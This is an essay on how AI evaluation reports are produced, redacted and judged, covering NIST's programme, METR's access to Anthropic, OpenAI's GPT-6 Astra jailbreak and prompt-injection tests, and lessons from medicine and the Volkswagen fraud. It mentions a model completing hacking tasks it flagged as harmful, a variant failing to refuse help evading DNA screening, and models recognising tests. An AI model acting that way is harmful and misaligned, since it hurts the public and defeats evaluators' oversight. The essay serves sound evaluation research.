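In July 2026 NIST launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme based on secret data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes two ways to take part. Researchers can contribute original datasets and tasks, and NIST will test leading models on them and return the comparative results. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with competitors on the same criteria, without seeing the datasets.

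AITE is voluntary and will expand in four phases, starting with a limited number of outside models and tasks. The first tests are for models that handle both images and text, and they cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, so they don't replace tests of hacking or weapons capabilities. NIST also warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance in other uses, and that publishing a result doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

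When tasks are secret, outsiders can't find the faulty ones. In the hacking test, 12 tasks have no known solution. If all the tasks were secret and the evaluator didn't mention that 12 had no known solution, readers would count those 12 failures against the model. Someone independent should therefore inspect a secret test set before anyone relies on the scores.

### What METR may publish about Anthropic

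According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. By 2026 the main question was how much a developer could remove from an evaluator's report.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

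On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computation or training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to study that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

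NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the main terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

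Punto Informatico reports that the redactions must fall into limited categories defined in advance, and gives the three kinds of excluded information as examples. But METR doesn't receive that information, so it couldn't publish it anyway. The most important redactions will probably concern information METR has seen, such as training information.

METR has better terms than most. Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators:

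| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

If a first-tier report contains no serious criticism, the evaluator may have found no problem, or Anthropic may not have approved the criticism. The evaluator should state the report's tier so that readers know whether the second explanation is possible. No general standard requires this. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

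### What a redaction can tell a reader

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study began before the October arrangement, is separate from it, and had looser terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

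METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic's commercial interest also favours secrecy, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

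How much a redaction matters depends largely on the statement that comes with it. METR's own statements have varied a great deal:

| METR's work | What it disclosed about redactions | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (2025) | They covered details of the assurance checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and did not affect the conclusions | In METR's view, the redactions can be ignored |
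| Frontier Risk Report (2026) | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted | The noted redactions are the ones to worry about |
| Anthropic acceleration study (2026) | They covered most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't check |

The conclusions of the acceleration study may still be right. METR saw the evidence and had little reason to exaggerate. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have reached a different conclusion from it. When evidence is this ambiguous, a second independent review would be more useful than a longer statement from METR.

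A redaction alone is weak evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a detail is alarming, and that developers redact 60% of alarming details and 40% of reassuring ones. Learning that the developer redacted this detail should raise the reader's estimate only to 39%. The length of a redaction is also a poor guide to its importance, since one missing number can matter more than ten missing pages.

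Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but they can't tell from the final version of a report whether its emphasis was changed, for example by taking a warning off the first page. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, although the researchers said the main conclusions were unchanged.

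A public version can also sound more certain than the private one. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

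METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the judgment was.

### The 41% for three audiences

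Suppose an outside evaluator ran the hacking test. The evaluator has decided to share 100 of the 200 tasks with the developer and keep the other 100 secret. The public version could read:

"The model solved 63% of 200 hacking tasks with safeguards off, our best harness, and up to ten attempts per task. With safeguards on, an ordinary harness, and one attempt per task, it solved 41% in the first run and an average of 40.8% over five runs. Each attempt could use up to two million tokens. Twelve tasks have no known solution. We did not test the safeguards against skilled attackers. We are withholding the tasks to keep them out of training data. We are also withholding the code of our best harness because attackers could use it. A government institute has examined the tasks and the code, and its statement follows."

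The institute's attestation should include what it did not check:

"We read all 200 tasks, the code of both harnesses, and 50 transcripts we chose at random. The public report describes them accurately, and we agree with the reasons for withholding them. We did not repeat the test or verify the developer's statement that the model never saw the tasks in training. Neither the evaluator nor the developer could edit this attestation."

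To write it, the institute needs a much fuller version:

"We enclose all 200 tasks, the 188 known solutions, the code of both harnesses, every transcript, and the network logs. We will share tasks 1–100 with the developer and keep tasks 101–200 secret. In the first run, the model solved 43 of the shared tasks and 39 of the secret ones. All runs shared a store of software packages, and we have not ruled out that one run could read what another left there. We ask you not to test the secret tasks on any service that may store them."

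The 43 and 39 are a baseline for later models. If next year's model solves 70 of the shared tasks and 45 of the secret ones, the gap will be too large to be due to chance, and contamination will be the likely cause.

The developer needs to know what to fix:

"With your safeguards on, the model solved 82 of 200 tasks in the first run. We enclose tasks 1–100 and the transcripts of the 43 it solved. In 17 of these transcripts, the model's reasoning includes a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model still completed the task. With safeguards off, we measured 63%, which is above your 50% threshold. Before release, skilled testers should attack the safeguards with our best harness and ten attempts per task. We are keeping the other 100 tasks to test your next model."

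The developer gets transcripts that the public can't have, but it doesn't get the secret tasks, because it is the party most able to train on them. All three versions need to support the same conclusion about the model. If the institute read the full version and thought the public version was too reassuring, the evaluator would have to reword it, even if every number in it was correct.

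## How to judge a report, and what makes disclosure effective

Few people who rely on a model report have time to check all of it. They can save time by asking eight questions about one result at a time, starting with those that could make the rest unnecessary.

1. What is the claim? The reader should find the conclusion that uses the result and decide whether the result supports it or only something narrower. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A high refusal rate on single prompts is therefore weak support for a claim about users who keep trying.
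2. Which version did the evaluator test? The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI sped up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times to dispute a safety judgment about Claude Mythos 5.2. He also points out that the estimate was for a different internal model, and argues that the two are close enough. A reader can disagree with him only because he names the models.
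3. Which safeguards were on? A phrase such as "with mitigations" doesn't answer this.
4. What was the budget? The reader should compare the attempts, tokens, time and money with what a likely attacker could afford.
5. How much does the score vary? If the report gives no margin of error, dividing 100 by the square root of the number of tasks gives a rough one, in points, for scores near 50%. For 33 questions it is about 17 points.
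6. What other conditions did the evaluator try? The most useful results are those in which only one condition changed.
7. Which assumptions does the result need, and who checked them?
8. What result would have changed the conclusion? If no score would have delayed the release or led to another safeguard, the test did not inform the decision, however carefully the evaluator ran it.

Most reports leave some of these questions unanswered. For each one, the reader can assume the answer least favourable to the claim and check whether the claim still holds. Suppose a developer reports that a model is not dangerous because it solved 41% of 200 hacking tasks, but doesn't say how many attempts the model had. The least favourable answer is one attempt, since more attempts could have raised the score above the developer's 50% threshold. If the developer instead claimed that the model was reliable enough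 for nightly security checks, the least favourable answer would be that 41% was the best of several runs. This reading is pessimistic, but the developer can correct it by publishing the number of attempts.

### Reading OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed it on three dates later that month. According to the change log, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that the test was misconfigured, and added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone quoting the card should therefore give the date of the version they used. None of the logged changes concerns the jailbreak tests.

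In one of those tests, automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their strategy after each answer. To pass, the model must resist all *n* attacks in the budget. The table compares OpenAI's description of this test with what a reader needs to know.

| Question | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra is OpenAI's most robust frontier model to date in both its fixed-prompt and multi-turn tests | Whether it is robust enough for any particular use |
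| Version | GPT-6 Astra; scores for older models may come from later versions of them | Whether the tested version was identical to the released one |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards, such as classifiers, were off | A full list of them, and the result of the same attacks with them on |
| Budget | Success at different numbers of attempts | Turns per attempt, and the computation each attacker could use |
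| Spread | Nothing in the description | Number of harmful requests and of repeated runs |
| Other conditions | Different attack budgets, and a separate test with fixed prompts | The model's reasoning effort, and whether it matters |
| Assumptions | The attackers played no part in training and were "quite different" from those that did | How often the grading was wrong, and how the attackers compare with skilled people |
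| What would change the conclusion | Nothing in the description | A score that would have delayed release or led to more safeguards |

OpenAI states the safeguards and the scoring rule clearly, which matters because a reader who mistook this for a test of the whole product would think the product easier to attack than it is. Surprisingly, OpenAI doesn't state the reasoning effort. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, which covers most use, and capability tests at the highest.

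Some of the omissions hardly affect the claim that Astra is more robust than its predecessors. If every model faced the same attackers for the same number of turns, that number probably wouldn't change the ranking. But it would matter a great deal to a bank that wanted to know how often an attacker would succeed.

How OpenAI chose the attacks matters more for the comparison. In the fixed-prompt test, attacker models were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says this is why the older models score lower. Suppose an old and a new model each refuse 90% of a large pool of attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the old model, the old model refuses none of them and the new model still refuses 90%, so the new model looks far better even though the two are equally robust.

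Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps rule out that Astra had merely learned the attacks, but it does not correct for choosing attacks that worked on older models. The multi-turn attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises, and the description does not specify which models those exercises targeted. The test is still decent evidence that Astra improved, because the attackers adapted to its answers, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

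The same card reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79%. The gain is easier to see in the rate of successful attacks, which fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. But this score is an average per query and doesn't require the model to resist all *n* attacks, so readers can't compare it with the jailbreak result.

### What audits of real reports have found

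One worked example can't show whether such gaps are normal. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could then comment.

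Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully by at least one. No single evaluation came close to 16. The best in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. So a rival had published much of the kind of information each developer left out, which makes it harder to argue that the information was too sensitive or too expensive to include.

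No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the concrete evidence that would have overturned its conclusions about capability. For example, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with sensitive details removed, which would reveal little to an attacker and cause little contamination.

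Some omissions could change a reader's conclusion. In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On one test the experts had faced a harder format, which flatters the model.)

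All three authors also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could grade the same reports differently. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison is a baseline and does not measure compliance.

In a much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 public results of all kinds, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, into one database. They then checked whether each result came with the minimum settings needed to repeat it. These were the token limit and temperature for an ordinary test, and also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run for an agent.

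At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The token limit was missing for 95.6%, and the plan and limits were always missing for agents. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

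These figures describe what the database contains, which may be less than what the evaluators published. If a developer gave the temperature in a PDF and the database took the score from a leaderboard, the temperature would count as missing. The same problem affects the finding that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the expected documentation. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card describing them, so the database probably had no card for the median benchmark. The results still fairly describe what someone comparing scores on leaderboards will find.

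Reuel and colleagues also found that, for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance alone, which the threshold does not account for. But readers should not assume that a second evaluator would get the same result as a single published score.

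In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, which cover a model's training data, computation and effects as well as its evaluation. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall from 58 to 40 came from stricter indicators and a different set of companies, so it doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. The range of scores is more informative, because it shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

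### What has changed since the 2025 reports

Several reports from late 2026 contain information that Reed and colleagues found missing or scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the risk level they help to assess, so readers can at least see which decision each test informed. The card also discloses unfavorable results. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that it observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted how readily the models refuse, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

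Outside evaluators have also become more specific. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the date of each step. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It had 15 weekdays in all, compared with four business days for GPT-6 Astra, but only a week with the updated versions.

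The report also shows why the model version and its safeguards should be among the first things a reader checks. SecureBio tested variants with the full production safeguards, one with the biological classifiers off, and a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards. An early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

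Reports still rarely state what would have changed the conclusion. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether 20 days would have been enough to cross the threshold, or whether feasibility was the deciding factor.

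These individual examples come from some of the more open companies and evaluators, so they don't show whether reporting has improved on average. Finding that out would take another count under STREAM.

### What other fields have measured

Medicine has tested reporting rules for longer than any comparable field. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials. Turner and colleagues (2012), in a review for the research organisation Cochrane, combined 50 evaluations of more than 16,000 trial reports. On 25 of 27 measures, journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports than journals that did not, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how many reports adequately explained how researchers had kept staff from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get, at 45% in endorsing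 journals and 22% in others.

Journals that endorse CONSORT may not owe all of their better reporting to the checklist, because better journals may be more likely to endorse it. Hopewell and colleagues (2012) avoided part of this problem by following five leading medical journals before and after a CONSORT checklist for abstracts was published. In the two journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, abstracts soon contained 5.4 of nine items on average, 53% more than expected from the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no such improvement, including those that only mentioned the checklist to authors.

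A complete report can still be wrong. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in the same five journals against the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. In 58, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) compared eight US policies on disclosure to the public, including nutrition labels and financial reports. They concluded that disclosure works only when readers use the information in their everyday decisions and the disclosing firms respond to those decisions. Consistent with this, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts had 30% to 44% fewer violations when they had to mail their customers a yearly quality report.

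The most famous example of effective disclosure is less well supported. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles restaurants had to display hygiene grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and found no evidence of this effect. They attributed much of the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak. Arguments from restaurant grades to AI reports therefore rely on a result that may not be real.

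The strongest evidence on independent checking comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while a second team measured some of the factories again. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

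### Volkswagen and the published test

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the obvious argument against publishing test conditions. In the US laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

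Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

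Secret test conditions would have made the cheating harder, but also made it harder for the researchers to show that the laboratory and road results conflicted. A better remedy is to keep the published test and add another whose conditions the manufacturer can't predict. An AI evaluator can do the same by publishing the conditions of a finished test, keeping the tasks for the next one secret, and checking the result against real use.

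Firms can benefit from a predictable test without breaking the law. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, found that European cars emitted more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests, by about 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015. Much of the gap came from legal choices, such as how manufacturers prepared cars for the test. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on tasks resembling a well-known benchmark, the score will overstate how well the model works for customers, even if the developer honestly reports every setting.

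The AI case is harder in one respect, because a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. An AI developer could therefore be honest about the test conditions and still publish a result that doesn't hold in real use.

### Five features that might make disclosure work

A fixed format is the easiest option to introduce, but developers may still leave parts of it blank. The 2024 study of about 32,000 model cards found that the evaluation section was among those most often left empty, even though authors had a common template. This fits the CONSORT evidence, where enforcement by editors mattered more than having a checklist. A format probably helps readers notice a blank, but it gives developers little reason to fill it.

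Comparability may provide some of that reason. The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions of the Transparency Index, which used the same 100 indicators. In the second edition, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers had asked the companies for this information directly, and there was no control group, so it isn't clear how much the ranking contributed. Still, this is some of the best evidence that AI developers will disclose more when they are compared with each other. The indicators measure disclosure, not safety, so a high score is little evidence that the tests were good.

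The direct evidence for independent verification in AI comes from individual cases. In one, SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness, and OpenAI changed the model before release. Nobody knows how many weaknesses outside evaluators miss, or how many OpenAI would have found alone. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence, but it concerned pollution readings that a second team could repeat in a day. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise. However, it would use them only "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when.

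The case for a duty to explain omissions rests almost entirely on analogy. British listed companies must either follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) studied 245 of these companies and found that compliance rose between 1998 and 2004, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AI developer could similarly write "for security reasons" beside every gap. The duty would be more useful if an independent party had to attest to each omission.

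The case for penalties also rests mostly on analogy. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk took effect in January 2026, too recently to show whether it changes what developers write. US law requires many clinical trial researchers to publish their results within a year and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that researchers had reported on time in only 41% of 4,209 trials, and that the regulator had never imposed a fine. Volkswagen faced a real threat of penalties and cheated anyway, presumably because it didn't expect to be caught.

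| Feature | Evidence in AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Weak, since many authors leave the evaluation section empty | Moderate, mainly where editors enforced the format |
| Comparability | Suggestive, from the Transparency Index | Mixed |
| Independent verification | Individual cases | Strong, from a randomised experiment |
| Duty to explain omissions | Almost none | Weak, with many empty explanations |
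| Penalties for false statements | None yet | Little effect where detection or enforcement is unlikely |

The features depend on one another. An auditor needs a definite statement to check, and penalties work only if someone can prove that the statement was false. If a government could add only one feature to the current voluntary system, independent verification would probably be the best choice, because it can uncover errors the developer doesn't know about as well as those the developer would like to hide.

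### Superficial compliance, deadlines and dependent evaluators

Critics of reporting standards reasonably worry that developers will meet the requirements on paper without testing their models any better. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted towards treating healthier patients. The figures were accurate, but some very sick patients were worse off. A developer could similarly choose tests its model will pass and document them fully.

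Disclosure is more effective when developers fix some of their choices before they know the results. Goldacre's team could detect missing outcomes only because the researchers had registered their plans. An AI developer could register the tests it intends to run, the budget, and the scores that would change its decision, and still depart from the plan if it gave a reason. Hardly anyone seems to do this publicly. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan and found it empty for every benchmark, partly because the field is new.

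Developers can also object that this takes time they don't have just before a release. Repeating a test under several conditions can be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to do it only for results close to a threshold. Reporting the conditions takes much less work, because the harness already needs the token limit, the model version and the number of attempts to run. Reed and colleagues note that some of the missing details, such as the number of questions and the human experts' scores, were already in the benchmark's original paper. Reuel and colleagues warn that separate forms duplicate work and that few people have adopted them. Their tool therefore extracts the information automatically, but only if someone has recorded it.

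A developer can add secondary details after release, as OpenAI did when it updated the Astra card. But it should not wait until then to publish the test conditions for the results that justified the release, because the public will already have the model.

The objection that evaluators depend on the firms they assess is harder to answer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose for its first embedded evaluation, also has a business relationship to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Neither firm's press release about the evaluation addressed this possible conflict of interest.

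Refusing payment from AI companies only partly removes an evaluator's conflict of interest, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report still risks losing the access it needs for future reports. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and it has disclosed that these "incentivize a cordial relationship".

Evaluators have responded mainly with disclosure. The AEF-1 standard covers conflicts of interest as well as working conditions, and SecureBio follows its own extended version in every assessment. This lets a reader see that an evaluator had four days, or that the developer is also a client. But disclosure doesn't give the evaluator more time or bargaining power. Factory auditors in Gujarat became more honest when someone other than the factories assigned them, paid them and checked their work.

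An AI equivalent would be a fund that developers pay into and a public body that assigns the evaluators and has a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations have the skills and security to test the most capable models. The central fund and the repeated tests would be easier to copy, but developers would still have to give access to evaluators they had not chosen. This is why Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but, according to NPR, does not require it.
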